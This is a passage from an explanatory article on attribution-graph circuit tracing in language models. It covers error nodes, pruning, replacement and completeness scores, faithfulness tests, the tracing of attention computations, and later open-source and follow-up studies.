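Because the graph is linear, Wright's path coefficients, Pearl's path-specific effects and Shapley Flow's credits all give these numbers. The edge values are in different units, though. The edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" contributes 0.8 to the "Texas" feature. Each unit of "Texas" adds 3 to the logit, so the edge's share of the output is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

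The background also differs from the one used in patching. The contributions start from zero, with every token embedding and error node switched off, a state that no text produces. They divide up the logit itself instead of the difference between two prompts. The graph therefore includes what similar prompts have in common, such as features that indicate only that a prompt is about maths. Lindsey and colleagues call these parts "boring" but essential. Patching between two sums would cancel them out. However, a feature that raises the scores of all capitals equally gets full credit for its contribution to "Austin", although it does not favour Austin over Sacramento.

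The thresholds are a more serious complication, because adding up paths of several steps works only if every active feature stays active. Suppose "say Austin" needs an input of at least 2.5, and "Texas" supplies 2 while "say a capital" supplies 1. The feature then turns on only when both are present. Removing either one would reduce its activation from 3 to 0, but the graph still assigns 2 to "Texas" and 1 to "say a capital". A Shapley value would give each of them 1½, because it divides the interaction equally between them. Linearising makes the contributions add up by leaving out this interaction, so the agreement with Shapley Flow holds only for the linearised graph.

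### What error nodes and pruning leave out

Error nodes, like the noise nodes of Shapley Flow, have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A noise node represents causes outside the graph, while an error node represents something the original model computed from the same prompt. In the example, the error node contributes 0.6 to the logit. If that part of the calculation also started from the word "Dallas", the word's total contribution would be 3.5 instead of 2.9, but the graph would not show this.

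Many error nodes can make a path impossible to trace. Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware that the user had disguised with scrambled capitals and letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what had activated the refusal features.

Two scores measure how much the features explain. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes, which is 4.9/5.5 ≈ 0.89 in the made-up example. The *completeness score* is more lenient. It is the share of the input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. When the 18-layer model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the scores were 0.61 and 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they were 0.37 and 0.78.

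Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's inputs to sum to 1. In the resulting matrix A, powers of A give the influence along paths of each length, and the total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Default pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one made-up acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

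After pruning, the visible edges into a node no longer add up to its preactivation, and 80% of the influence does not mean 80% of the logit. For example, a node with inputs of +5 and −4 has a preactivation of 1, but their shares of the influence in the pruning scores are 5/9 and 4/9. Removing the −4 input would leave a total of 5, which is five times the true value.

### How well the substitute matches the original

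To test whether the substitute works like the original, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes inside both models and compared the effects. For the 18-layer model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is partly responsible.

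A second test, on 20 prompts, switched off each feature in the original model and measured the effect on later features. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects. That is encouraging, but the test used the same kind of intervention as the Dallas experiments, so some of the direct effects were again certain to match the graph.

The paths also depend on which substitute the researchers train. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph built from per-layer transcoders contains a chain of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merges them into features in the first layer. In one comparison on this prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. Shorter paths are easier to read, but the cross-layer graph can't show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each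 other, as the per-layer graph does. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from those successes, and even they cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The researchers also identify two problems that a better reconstruction alone would not solve.

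One limitation is that the graphs show only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar names switch them off. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are missing from the graph, even though the model had to suppress them to answer. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

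The other is that features can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Grouping features by hand hides this specificity within a single graph but makes it hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues list related objections that outside researchers have raised to sparse autoencoders. Narrow features can take over cases that belong to a more general one, there is no canonical set of features, and the features do poorly at classifying text and steering models. Other critics found that scores for a circuit's faithfulness change a lot with seemingly minor details of the test. These broader objections matter here because attribution graphs use the same kind of feature. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that feature circuits vary from one example to the next, which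 is a further reason not to generalise from one prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues call the method a stepping stone and doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term choice. They also warn that if the method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

### Explaining attention

Freezing the attention patterns makes the edges linear, but the graph then can't show why a head attends to a particular word, which is sometimes the main question. For example, after a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, Haiku continues a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph connects the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Likewise, for a multiple-choice question, the graph only traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options.

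Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. A head's attention score is a product of the query side (the word that attends) and the key side (the word it attends to). If we write each side as a sum of features with activations a and directions v, the score becomes

score = Σ over query features i and key features j of a_i · a_j · (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j)

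plus terms for biases and errors. Each term belongs to a *pair* of features and is zero if either is missing, as in the earlier example Y = X1·X2. The method lists the pair's contribution without dividing it between the two features, which preserves the information that both were necessary.

In the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attend to names, and particularly to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" for these heads only, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads. Freezing the attention of the other heads more than halved the number needed, so backup heads were probably compensating.

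In the multiple-choice prompt, the heads attend to the option that carries "correct answer" features, and moving those features to a wrong option changed the model's choice. How the model computes these features remains unclear because error nodes hide some of their inputs.

The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. They can then divide the attention part of an edge among individual heads. But the method loses some of the linearity, because the edges again pass through the original MLP layers, and a contribution may hold only very close to the prompt in question. The method also explains only the attention *scores*, not the final pattern, which divides a fixed amount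 of attention among the words.

### Open-source versions and later tests

Since only Anthropic can run these experiments on Haiku, much of the later work uses models with public weights. Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski that computes the graphs and lets users test them by setting features to chosen values. On the website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

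Some newer studies keep the linear edges but change the features or the model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders in a Gemma 3 model that reads both images and text. Human experts must still work out the final circuit from the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates much of the grouping into supernodes. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also traces one prompt at a time, but follows the signals that attention heads use to communicate. On the name task in several languages, it found that the circuits shared components but used different signals in each language, which a list of components would not show.

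Better transcoders have only slightly reduced the influence of error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared several designs on 100 prompts. Its own design, in which the layers share one budget of active features, had a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902. A version that allocated the same total budget layer by layer scored 0.577 and 0.894. So even in the best of these graphs, about 38% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes.

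*DifFRACT* (2026) extended the method to image generators and tested whether it could help correct a model's default assumption about colour without damaging the object in the picture. In SD3.5-medium, intervening on features chosen from the attribution graph corrected the colour more often, and destroyed the object less often, than the simpler approach of choosing features that tended to be active together. But the graph-based intervention still destroyed a third of the objects.
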